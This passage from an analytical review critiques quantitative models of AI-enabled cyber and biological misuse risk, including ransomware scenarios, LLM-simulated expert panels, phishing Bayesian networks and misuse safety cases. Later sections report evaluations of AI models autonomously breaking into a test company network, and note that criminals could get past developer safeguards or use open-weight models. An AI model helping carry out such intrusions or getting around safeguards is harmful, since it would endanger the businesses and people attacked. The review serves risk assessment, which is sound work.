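The experts also disagreed seriously about some probabilities, especially the chance that a victim pays. Some thought AI would help criminals find more damaging data and write more persuasively. Others thought the decision to pay depended on company policy and on professional negotiators, whom AI would not outmatch.

Murray and colleagues caution that the experts may have disagreed less about probabilities than about quantities simply because a probability cannot exceed 1. If one expert thinks AI leaves the chance of getting into a network at 60% and another thinks it makes success certain, their estimates differ by a factor of only 1.7, whereas estimates of the number of groups can differ by a factor of 10 or 100. The cap could also explain why disagreement about probabilities did not grow with task difficulty. For the hardest tasks, several experts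 put the probability of success at some steps near 100%, which left little room for their estimates to differ.

The contrast is therefore weak evidence that experts understand probabilities better. But the cap limits AI's real effect as well as the experts' answers, so it also affects which parameters dominate. A step that already succeeds 80% of the time cannot add much to uncertainty about AI uplift, even if little is known about it. The cap matters here because the baselines in this scenario are high. In GovAI's biological model, laboratory success among STEM graduates starts at about 1%, so the cap hardly matters.

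Comparing one step with one quantity also understates how much overall success probability matters. If AI made all six steps certain, the overall chance of a paid ransom would rise about 30-fold. An expert whose estimates were 1.3 times a colleague's at every step would get an overall probability nearly five times as high.

Murray and colleagues also found that estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench difficulty than with Cybench difficulty. They suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to real attacks, or that its five tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty. Another possible reason is that they used BountyBench for both the number of groups and the attempt rate, neither of which has an upper limit.

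### Experts played by language models

Nine scenarios at eight weeks each would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues tried using simulated experts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst, and checked its answers against the human experts' answers for the ransomware scenario.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply, so if two of the quantities were each 70% too low, total risk would be about 11 times too low. The human experts did expect a much larger increase in total risk from AI than the simulated experts, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten.

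The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and their combined distribution had thinner tails. In the human results, extreme outcomes became more prominent as AI became more capable, which makes sense because the experts were judging systems that did not yet exist. The simulated results had no such pattern, and some estimates even fell when the AI system became able to do a harder task.

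This matters for ranking because SaferAI's AI-uplift estimates in the other eight scenarios come only from simulated experts. If all their intervals were too narrow by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, the log-variance shares would not change. But uneven narrowing could reverse the ranking, as overconfidence about severity did in the invented model. Uneven errors are plausible, given the close match on probabilities and the poor match on quantities.

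The direction of the error also depends on the language model. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz also worked on the SaferAI study.) The table gives the median final estimates for AI that can solve the hardest task. The last row is the product of the two medians.

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
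| Attacking groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,400 | 158,000 |

GPT-5.1 gave somewhat more cautious estimates than the humans, while Claude Opus 4.1's estimates implied 13 times as many attempts as the humans' did. Both models listed the same constraints, such as police action and a limited supply of victims, but derived very different numbers from them. Giving a model different specialists to play made much less difference, so five simulated experts on one model are much less varied than five people. After the feedback round, estimates from different specialists on the same model differed by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 points for the same specialist on different models.

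Lorenz and Fritz traced one large gap between human and simulated experts to the wording of a question. The briefing gave an average ransom of $550,000 when the victim pays and a payment rate of 30%. The human experts started from $550,000, as intended, but four of the five simulated experts on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, 70% lower. After they clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level. The same misreading might explain some of SaferAI's gap of up to 70%, but that is a guess based on the matching figure, and SaferAI used a different model.

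Feedback between rounds made this error worse. The only simulated expert running on Claude Opus 4.1 that had started from the correct figure lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the others' estimates were out of line with its own. A modeller who looked only at the final round would have seen closer agreement on the wrong quantity.

Direct evidence also shows that simulated intervals can be too narrow. When Lorenz and Fritz had language models predict the known scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, the models' ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by first-round differences and disagreement between models rather than by the final spread within a panel.

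Human panels are an imperfect standard too. In an earlier study by some of the SaferAI researchers, two expert panels both estimated the probability of developing working malware with AI help, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Nine other ransomware experts might have produced a noticeably different distribution, and perhaps a different ranking.

### Do profitable attacks attract more attempts?

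SaferAI's model treats the number of groups, the attempt rate and the damage per attack as independent, except that each run takes its parameters from a single expert. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, challenged this in an online discussion with the SaferAI team. He argued that if attacks became very profitable, criminals would launch many more. Defenders who were losing a lot of money would also spend more on security, so further attacks would bring diminishing returns.

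The first effect widens the range of total harm by making high damage coincide with many attempts, while the second narrows it by limiting harm when it would otherwise be highest. The case of LockBit, a ransomware service whose affiliates attacked more than 2,500 victims over four years, suggests that both can happen. Police disrupted it in February 2024, but the number of ransomware groups listing victims then rose from 43 to 68.

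A rough estimate of the size of the effect uses SaferAI's baseline intervals for the number of groups (40-fold) and attempts per group (6.7-fold), and an assumed tenfold interval for damage per attack. It treats all three quantities as log-normal and holds the success probability fixed.

| Correlation between attempts and damage | Interval for attempts × damage | Interval with number of groups included |
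|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8-fold | 71-fold |
| 0 | 20-fold | 115-fold |
| 0.5 | 38-fold | 178-fold |
| 0.8 | 54-fold | 228-fold |

A correlation of 0.5 nearly doubles the width of the interval for the first two parameters together. It also raises mean harm by about 22%, even though neither parameter's distribution has changed, because attacks now tend to be more costly in years with more attempts. The effect on the total is smaller, since the number of groups contributes most of the variance here.

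The SaferAI team agreed that independence is a limiting assumption. They could relax it with copulas, functions that join separate distributions with a chosen degree of dependence. But experts would have to estimate that dependence, and the team was not sure that a model with badly estimated correlations would be better than one with none. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, which at five levels of AI capability would mean 225 more questions for people who already had 50. Still, leaving out a correlation sets it to zero, which is also an estimate. Modellers could ask about only the two or three most important pairs, or test a few plausible values as in the table.

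Roger's wider objection was that correlations matter less than whether the model includes every consideration that could greatly change the answer, such as government intervention, new kinds of attack and defenders' own use of AI. He thought experts would do better to estimate total damage directly, since they could then take all of these into account. He added that if experts agreed on the narrow questions but not on the total, the modellers' choice of structure would be hiding the disagreement.

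The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. The confusion over ransoms gives this some support, since even that narrow question could be read in two ways. The team also cited older research in which people made better estimates by breaking a problem into parts, but acknowledged that this might not hold for AI risk. They hope to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to calibrate the detailed model. Real losses could eventually provide another check. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that a model needs revising if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change.

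A sensitivity analysis can rank only the parameters that a model contains. SaferAI's model holds defences constant and assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so neither defences nor access can appear in its ranking. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past an AI company's safeguards. If the interval for that factor ran from 5% to 50%, the factor would have more log variance than the baseline attempt rate.

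## Nine cyber scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage

Murray and colleagues modeled nine cyber scenarios, including ransomware against smaller firms. They ran a global sensitivity analysis on all nine. No other published misuse model seems to include one.

| Attacker level | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, an amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Smaller firms and regional banks |
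| OC2, one to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | Smaller organisations with sensitive data, such as clinics and law firms |
| OC2 | Phishing to steal passwords for resale | Smaller firms |
| OC3, about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Smaller firms |
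| OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms |
| OC4, a leading cyber institution | Sabotage of the power supply | Regional utility with about 500,000 customers |
| OC4 | Sabotage of the power supply | Multi-state utility with 7 to 9 million customers |
| OC5, a leading state's top cyber unit | Espionage | Major defence and aerospace contractor |

Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have happened often and left out those where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Finding that AI raises the risk in most of these scenarios is therefore only weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. The nine estimates also don't add up to total cyber risk. Each covers a narrow type of attack, and the password-resale scenario includes harm from later ransomware attacks, so it may overlap with the ransomware models.

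They estimated each scenario at three levels of AI: the baseline, the best systems of October 2025, and "saturated" AI that can reliably solve every task on both benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The October 2025 level required a rough conversion. On BountyBench, the best result they knew of came from an OpenAI coding agent running o3, which had found five of the software flaws. In their difficulty ranking of 47 tasks, those five were in positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. Positions 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding position 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three harder ones. They also suspect the level is too low, because the public BountyBench results did not yet cover newer models.

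### Do all four factors contribute equally to the uncertainty?

For each scenario and AI level, Murray and colleagues calculated Borgonovo's delta for the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success probability and damage per attack. They show the deltas only in a chart. They observe that knowing any one factor would not be enough to explain the distribution of total risk, "indicating that all factors contribute similarly to the overall uncertainty".

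That conclusion doesn't follow from the observation, because the deltas can all be well below 1 whether the factors contribute equally or very unequally. In the invented model at the start, severity has a delta of 0.44, where 1 would mean it explained everything, so no single factor is sufficient there either. Yet severity accounts for 72% of the log variance and the attempt rate for 4%.

For one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, the researchers also publish simulated experts' estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles of each factor, which allow a direct check. The table gives log-variance shares and approximate deltas calculated from those percentiles, assuming the factors are independent and log-normal. It uses the victim's recovery cost as the damage because that is much larger than the average ransom.

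| Factor | 90% interval, October 2025 AI | Log-variance share | Delta | Log-variance share, saturated AI | Delta, saturated AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.44 to 15% (34-fold) | 45% | 0.28 | 33% | 0.22 |
| Attacking groups | 3.7 to 58 (16-fold) | 27% | 0.19 | 31% | 0.21 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 to 588 (8-fold) | 16% | 0.14 | 26% | 0.19 |
| Recovery cost | $280,000 to $1.8 million (7-fold) | 13% | 0.12 | 10% | 0.10 |

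The calculation reproduces the published totals well. For yearly harm at the October 2025 level, it implies a 200-fold interval, compared with 199-fold in the simulation ($8.8 million to $1.75 billion). For saturated AI, it implies a 91-fold interval, compared with 96-fold in the simulation.

"Similarly" fairly describes three of the four factors for saturated AI, but it is too strong at the October 2025 level, where success probability contributes more than three times as much log variance as recovery cost. The ratio of their deltas is only 2.3 to 1, which may partly explain why the researchers saw so little difference in their chart. This doesn't show that the other eight scenarios have the same pattern. For instance, the damage from a large power cut could easily be harder to estimate than a small firm's recovery costs.

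Success probability ranks first mainly because of three early steps: getting into the network, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights. The interval for running malicious code is 10% to 92% at the October 2025 level and 23% to 90% with saturated AI. Better AI raises the low end while the high end stays near its ceiling, so the interval for overall success shrinks from 34-fold to 13-fold and success probability no longer has a clear lead.

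This also complicates the paper's finding that uncertainty about total risk grows with AI capability in almost every scenario. For small-firm ransomware, the 90% interval widens in dollars, from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, but narrows by half in proportional terms, from 199-fold to 96-fold. The dollar width may matter for setting a budget, but judging how well the experts understand the risk requires the proportional width. The proportional narrowing is suspicious because the human experts who assessed the same scenario became less certain as AI improved.

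### What AI changes, and for which attackers

At the October 2025 level, expected yearly harm is above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and below it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. With saturated AI, the estimates are significantly higher still. Murray and colleagues describe these results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

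Amateur phishing shows the largest rise at the October 2025 level. The reason given by the simulated experts was that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. This is plausible, but neither benchmark tests persuasion. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the existing assumptions about AI and phishing in the language model used to simulate the experts, and little on the benchmark scores.

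The amount AI helps shows no clear trend from OC1 to OC5. The nine scenarios could hardly have revealed one, because OC1 and OC5 have only one scenario each, and the kind of attack and the target change along with the attacker. The two pairs of scenarios that differ only in the target are more informative, but their results differ. In the ransomware pair, AI increases the number of groups attacking small firms but hardly increases the number attacking large ones. In the power-supply pair, the number of attackers grows more for the large utility, especially between October 2025 and saturation, but the number of successful attacks grows less.

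The Shapley attribution divides the change caused by AI among the four factors, and no factor consistently has the largest share here either. A factor that accounts for most of the change in one scenario may be negligible or negative in another. The only consistent pattern is that attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. The simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to limit attempts however good the AI was. The contributions are somewhat less extreme for saturated AI.

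The researchers' other results help explain some of the scenarios. In the OC2 data-theft scenario, AI greatly increases the number of attacks but does not improve their chance of success. In the scenario of ransomware against large firms, AI improves the chance of success and barely changes the number of groups, yet total risk falls. Much of that fall is probably due to lower damage per attack, since the simulated experts thought AI might make criminals handle ransom demands worse.

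For small-firm ransomware, comparing each factor's most likely value with its baseline gives a rough estimate of how much it contributes to the change. At the October 2025 level, success probability accounts for 62% of the change, the number of groups for 21%, recovery cost for 9% and attempts for 8%. Success probability also contributes most to the uncertainty, while the share from attempts is twice as large for the uncertainty as for the change. Murray and colleagues use means in their own attribution, which would probably assign success probability a smaller share, because the intervals for several steps extend much further below the most likely value than above it.

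The published shares also don't show how much total risk changed. Suppose AI multiplied the number of attackers by 1.3 and the success probability by 0.8, and changed nothing else. Total risk would rise by only 4%, but the shares would be 54% and −46%, as large as those in a scenario where risk rose tenfold.

The shares also depend on how modellers define attempts and success. In several scenarios the researchers assume that preparation always succeeds, and treat a group that fails to prepare as making fewer attempts. If AI helps attackers prepare better, they have to count the benefit elsewhere, usually as a higher chance of success at a later step. Two modellers who agree about everything AI does could still divide its effect differently between attempts and success.

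### Why AI seems to reduce state espionage

The strangest result is that October 2025 AI lowers all four factors for state espionage, making it less harmful. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations, which they believe apply together.

One possibility is that AI really did hinder such attackers. The simulated experts thought that the tools of the time would slow down a top state unit and sometimes mislead it, but that a unit this capable would mostly avoid the problem. The expected reduction in each factor was therefore small, but the four factors are multiplied together, so if each falls by 15%, total risk falls by almost half.

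The other explanation has nothing to do with attackers. Some of the baseline distributions were wide and skewed, with a long tail of high values. The simulated experts had seen these baselines but often gave a much narrower and more symmetric interval for the world with AI. That lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. Take a PERT distribution with a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100. Its mean is

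$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 10 + 100}{6} = 23.5$$

If an expert thinks AI makes no difference and gives 10 again, with a range of 5 to 15, the resulting mean is 10. The model's output would then show AI reducing this factor by 57%.

Because the researchers measure the effect of AI as a ratio of means, a change in the shape of the distribution looks the same as a change in the risk. The Shapley attribution also uses means, so it has the same problem. Murray and colleagues suspect that this effect causes the negative contributions in three other scenarios (both OC2 scenarios and the denial-of-service attack).

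The two explanations are hard to tell apart using the published material, but the second alone could produce a fall as large as the one above. A state unit would also probably stop using a tool that made its work worse. The espionage result is therefore poor evidence that AI protects defence contractors.

In all nine scenarios, the baseline intervals come from the researchers' reading of crime statistics and case studies, whereas the intervals with AI come from experts simulated by a language model. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of AI with the difference between two ways of estimating. For small-firm ransomware, the interval for the number of groups shrinks from 40-fold at baseline to 16-fold with AI, although a world with AI should be harder to predict. Here the low end rose more than the high end, so the narrowing did not hide an increase. A simple check would be to have the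 same simulated experts estimate the baseline too, and to report the change in the median beside the change in the mean.

### From the AI of October 2025 to the AI of December 2026

The "current" level in these models is now badly out of date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity task AI could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Later models improved faster than that. Even at the February pace, the tasks AI could complete would have become about eight times longer between October 2025 and December 2026.

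The institute has its own set of 95 hacking puzzles, similar to Cybench's. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the puzzles at the second-highest difficulty level and 71% at the highest in spring 2026. The 12.5% in SaferAI's model is for finding an unknown flaw. The agents tested in *BountyBench* (2025) were already better at exploiting flaws, scoring between 32.5% and 67.5%.

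The December 2026 evidence goes beyond puzzles to a simulated company network called Zero Energy, described in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its designers reviewed it for security and did not plant a route in, so the AI had to find one. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so 11 times, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

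The institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

An outside test found a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

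These results put AI much closer to SaferAI's saturated level than to its October 2025 level. Once a system can solve every benchmark task, SaferAI's model gives the same estimate for it as for any more capable system, even though Irregular's top category shows that systems could still improve a lot beyond that point.

Entering 100% as the success probability would be a mistake, though. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true rate of at least 78% on that network (with 95% confidence), but repeated attacks on one network measure how reliable the AI is, not what share of companies it could break into. The network also had no security staff responding to alarms, and a setup error gave the AI more initial access than the testers had intended. A small firm with weak defences might be easier to attack than Zero Energy, and a well-monitored bank could be much harder.

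SaferAI also assumes in its models that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and the institute turned off the safeguards for its test. Criminals using the public version would have to bypass those safeguards. They could instead wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. The Decoder reported in 2026 that open-weight models had matched the cyber performance of the leading models from four months earlier, at a fraction of the cost. In 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. If a lag of 4 to 10 months also applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, criminals would have an equivalent without safeguards between April and October 2027. But the AI Security Institute warns that the shorter lag does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps of 2026.

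Defenders will use that time as well. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. SaferAI's models hold defences fixed, so their estimates would include the new attacks but not the defenders' response.

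### Cheap attempts and the attempt rate

The cost figures matter most for attempts per attacker, which was never the largest factor in SaferAI's attribution. Murray and colleagues based a ransomware group's attempt rate largely on their estimate that its staff have time for about 150 attempts a year. They assumed that attempts, including those that fail early, take one person about five days on average, and that six of the group's ten members carry out attacks. That would allow six attempts a week, which they halved because no group works with perfect efficiency. They concluded that money did not limit the number of attempts.

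An AI system that carries out the break-in by itself removes much of that staff time but saves only a few hundred dollars. At the $30,000 annual salary the researchers assume for a Russian specialist, five days of work cost about $600, compared with $168 for the AI. The larger change is that a group can run many copies of the AI at once, whereas skilled criminals are hard to recruit.

At $168 each, the baseline of 200 attempts a year would cost about $34,000. A group that spent its whole $1 million on attempts could make nearly 6,000, or 30 times the baseline. An OC2 attacker with $10,000 could afford 59, and an amateur with $1,000 could afford five. The amateur's five attempts may matter more than the group's 6,000, because amateurs previously couldn't make even one attempt of this quality. Cheap AI-run attacks therefore increase the number of attackers as well as the attempt rate, and they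 weaken the model's assumption that each attacker stays at a fixed level.

Several things would keep a group well below 6,000 attempts a year. At the baseline success rate of 6.4%, that many would produce about 380 successful break-ins instead of 13. Someone would have to negotiate with those victims and launder the payments from the 30% or so who paid. More attacks also attract more police attention, as the simulated experts pointed out, and an AI company might notice thousands of intrusions run from a few accounts.

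The success rate would probably not stay at 6.4% either. Using the researchers' figures, a technically successful attack earns a group $132,000 on average, after allowing for victims who refuse to pay and for the ransomware service's 20% share. If the AI's $168 fee were the only cost, an attempt would be worth making even with a 0.13% chance of success, or about one in 800. Groups could therefore profit from attacking firms they would once have ignored, which would raise the number of attempts and lower the average success rate. A modeller would overstate the harm by multiplying attempts by 30 and keeping the old success rate, or by estimating the two factors separately and treating them as independent. Even with a success rate of one in 800, each attempt would cause victims about $1,000 of expected harm.

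A higher upper limit on attempts could also change which parameter contributes the most uncertainty. For saturated AI, the simulated experts' 90% interval for attempts ends at 712 per group per year. If it ended at 6,000, attempts would account for 57% of the log variance instead of 26%, and success probability, now the largest contributor, would fall to 20%. The interval for total yearly harm would widen from about 90-fold to 360-fold. The budget allows at most 6,000 attempts, and a lower limit would have a smaller effect. But the simulated experts' estimates were mostly based on AI that helps criminals work faster, and an interval that stops at 3.6 times the baseline barely accounts for AI that does the work itself.

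Defenders could narrow this interval, because they can observe failed attempts. They would need to count only attempts to exploit a flaw. Murray and colleagues looked for such figures and found none.

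## Four smaller models and what they leave untested

Among the misuse models published since SaferAI's, the cyber model of Anterola and colleagues comes closest to having a global sensitivity analysis. They tested some of its inputs one at a time. For four smaller models, the modellers reported no sensitivity analysis and let only the success probability vary.

### Testing the total

Anterola and colleagues estimate how much harm AI adds to cybercrime each year. They divide cybercrime into ten types of attack, carried out by anyone from low-skilled criminals to state units. For each type, they calculate the usual product of attempts, success probability and harm per success, once with AI and once without, and then add up the differences. In their model, AI raises the number of attempts and, for all but the two most skilled levels of attacker, the success probability, while harm per success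 stays fixed. They estimate that the extra harm would be $67.9 billion a year if any customer could use a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, a leading system of April 2026.

That figure has no uncertainty interval, because they used single values and left Monte Carlo simulation for later. They did check how it changes when two of their assumptions vary. The table adds three results calculated from their figures: one for each end of the baseline range, and one that combines the lowest baseline with the strongest defences.

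| Assumption | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Central values | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year, not $500 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion a year | $136 billion |
| Defensive AI prevents half of the extra routine crime | $43.1 billion |
| Defensive AI prevents all of it | $18.3 billion |
| Lowest baseline, and defensive AI prevents all of it | $3.7 billion |

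The baseline matters most in this test, but the test doesn't show which parameter matters most. The figures for the ten types of attack were chosen to total $500 billion, and changing the baseline rescales everything at once. Cybercrime could cost $100 billion because attacks are rarer than assumed or because each one does less damage, and the test gives the same result in both cases.

They ran a third check on the success probability of skilled criminals. They had borrowed SaferAI's figures for ransomware to describe a different attack, in which other steps are the hardest, so they varied the figures for two of those steps. The overall success probability ranged from 5% to 12%. But this calculation only illustrates the method. The $67.9 billion estimate is based instead on a simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over in six out of ten attempts, so the check could not have changed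 it.

Anterola and colleagues compare their results with $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law. The law applies that figure to a single incident, so they use it only as a rough marker for a yearly total. The result in every row of the table is above $1 billion, so their conclusion that harm from public access exceeds the marker is much more secure than their estimate of that harm.

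The same is not true of access limited to vetted customers. Staying under $1 billion would require such limits to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, and nobody has measured how much they reduce it. If the plausible range for exposure were 0.5% to 10% of the public level, this factor would account for 63% of the log variance and the baseline for 37%.

Their biological model has no such figures, but it raises a problem that varying the numbers would miss. They divide an attack into six stages, and at two of them an attacker may have several alternative routes. If each of those two stages has three independent routes, and each route has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27% per stage. A modeller who entered 10% for both stages would underestimate overall success by a factor of about seven. They leave it to future expert panels to decide whether these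 stages really offer alternatives.

### Phishing as a Bayesian network

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a different kind of model in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. A node with no incoming arrows has one set of probabilities, while any other node needs a separate set for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Software can then calculate the probability of the final outcome, or work backwards from an observed outcome to its likely causes.

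The final outcome in their example is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Their proposed nodes include how well AI writes, how credible the message is, how much phishing defences detect and how quickly defenders adapt. The attacker's profile is also a node, so they assume no particular attacker. They recommend sensitivity analysis as one of the main uses of such a network but report no results from one, so their work does not show how much the outcome changes when any node changes.

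A small invented network shows what such an analysis could find. It has two starting nodes, the wording of the email and the strength of the company's filter. Three of its numbers come from a 2024 study that Jackson and colleagues cite: 54% of recipients clicked on a link in AI-written emails, compared with 12% for traditional ones, and an AI detector caught 97.25% of phishing emails. The rest are made up. Half of all emails have convincing wording, 70% meet a strong filter that works as well as that detector, and 30% meet a weak filter that catches 80%. The chance that an email gets a click is then

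$$(0.7 \times 0.0275 + 0.3 \times 0.2) \times (0.5 \times 0.54 + 0.5 \times 0.12) = 2.6\%$$

Now add an arrow from wording to filtering, so that a strong filter catches only 90% of the convincing emails.

| | No arrow | With the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary wording, then convincing | 0.95% to 4.3% (4.5-fold) | 0.95% to 7.0% (7.4-fold) |
| Strong filter, then weak | 0.9% to 6.6% (7.3-fold) | 2.9% to 6.6% (2.3-fold) |

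Adding the arrow changes which parameter has the larger effect, from the filter to the wording. A model that multiplies independent parameters can't represent this link, which is the best argument for using a network. But a network can require many estimates. A node with five incoming arrows, from nodes with three states each, needs 243 sets of probabilities. Jackson and colleagues expect producing these estimates to be the most laborious part of the work, and they found no standard method for turning the results of AI tests into probabilities.

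They prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because they think simulation usually needs historical data. That seems too strong, since both GovAI and SaferAI ran simulations using expert judgement.

Their example also does not estimate yearly harm, because it leaves out how many people send phishing emails, how many emails each sends and how much each success costs. The number of recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between spring 2020 and spring 2025, from about 275,000 to 1.13 million a quarter. This increase is about as large as the effect of wording in the first version of the invented network, but it would not change the chance that an employee opens any one email.

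### The time a novice will spend

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how an AI company could argue that its system adds only a small amount of risk. Part of the argument is a formula for expected yearly harm:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year and $D$ the expected damage from a successful one. $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to spend on an attempt, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The integral is therefore the average success probability. The company calculates $R$ with and without its AI system, and the difference is the harm the system adds. (The printed formula for the case without AI contains the success curve for the case with AI, evidently a misprint.)

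Clymer and colleagues model a lone novice attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. They assume that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes, and that the number of attempts and the damage stay the same.

The paper does not report a sensitivity analysis, though an interactive version of the model has been published. Its Monte Carlo simulations draw the dates on which attempts begin, so they represent chance, not uncertainty about the inputs. The paper describes the model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advises caution if a company's argument is very sensitive to the model's details.

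How long people persist matters a great deal. If success takes 12 months of work without AI and six months with it, the number of successes depends on how many people keep working that long. The first three rows of the table assume that a constant share of those remaining give up each month. The fourth uses the persistence figures from GovAI's model, which start with people who have already worked for a month.

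| How long people persist | Still trying at 12 months | Still trying at 6 months | Increase in risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months on average | 0.25% | 5% | 20-fold |
| 3 months on average | 1.8% | 13.5% | 7.4-fold |
| 6 months on average | 13.5% | 37% | 2.7-fold |
| GovAI's figures | 8% | 16% | 2-fold |

The same time saving multiplies risk by anything from 2 to 20, depending on how long people persist. AI makes a large difference when most people give up early, because many who would have quit can then succeed. A laboratory trial could measure the time saved, but persistence depends on motivation, which is about as hard to observe as intent.

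Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a modeller can make all of them conservative, meaning that they err towards overstating risk. This is difficult when the number of attempts is fixed. Suppose AI raises the number of attempts from 10 to 20 a year and the success probability from 1% to 5%. The true increase is 0.9 successes a year, from 0.1 to 1. If the modeller assumes 10 attempts both with and without AI, the formula gives an increase of 0.4. Assuming 20 gives 0.8, because the formula then wrongly counts the ten extra attempts in the world without AI. The error from assuming 20 is small when success without AI is rare, but the error from assuming 10 is not.

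### Scoring a language model's instructions

In Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, the attacker is an untrained person with no state behind them who follows a language model's instructions exactly. Two researchers at the Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine designed the score to express the danger of those instructions in casualties. In simplified form it is

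$$\text{score} = W\prod_{j} p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $W$ is the average number of casualties in past attacks with the same agent, $p_j$ is the chance of completing a step of type $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of such steps. To estimate the chance for each step, software finds the 20 most similar items in a dataset of known successes and failures, drawn partly from benchmark questions.

They tried this on a small open model with weakened safety training. They also asked two annotators with PhD-level training to judge the chance of success. The last row of the table combines those judgements with the same casualty figures, which Kim and Potluri did not do.

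| | A chemical agent | A bacterial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability, software | 0.82% | 1.18% |
| Success probability, annotators | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| Average casualties per past attack | 2,315 | 50 |
| Score, using the software's estimate | 18.9 | 0.58 |
| Score, using the annotators' estimate | 11.6 | 8.2 |

With the software's figures, the chemical agent scores 33 times higher than the other agent, although its success probability is lower. The difference comes entirely from the casualty figures, which are averages over five attacks for one agent and six for the other. With the annotators' figures, the gap shrinks to a factor of 1.4. The score is evidently sensitive both to severity, which has no uncertainty interval, and to the method of estimating success.

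Kim and Potluri nevertheless call the framework robust, because deviations of about 10% in the step probabilities change the score by only about 1%. But their derivation covers only the error from replacing different step probabilities with their average, where steps above the average largely cancel those below it. If every estimate is 10% too high, nothing cancels, and over ten steps the score is 2.6 times what it should be. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10%, the score's 90% interval would span a factor of about 2.8. Even the averaging error would be about 5% over ten steps if each differed from the average by 10%.

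The score covers only the making of the weapon, although the paper's diagram of an attack also includes research, procurement and deployment. It includes no comparison with an attacker who lacks AI, so it measures a level of threat rather than AI uplift. The score is a product of positive probabilities and so is always above zero, which undermines the paper's argument that a score above zero suggests such models can meaningfully lower barriers.

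Kim and Potluri's model also omits intent. To get a yearly total, they multiply the score by 30, the number of mass murders they count in the United States in 2017, which gives 568 casualties a year for the chemical agent. This assumes that every mass murderer would make one attempt with that agent. If one in a hundred did, the total would be about six. They say that the score is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

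### An early framework

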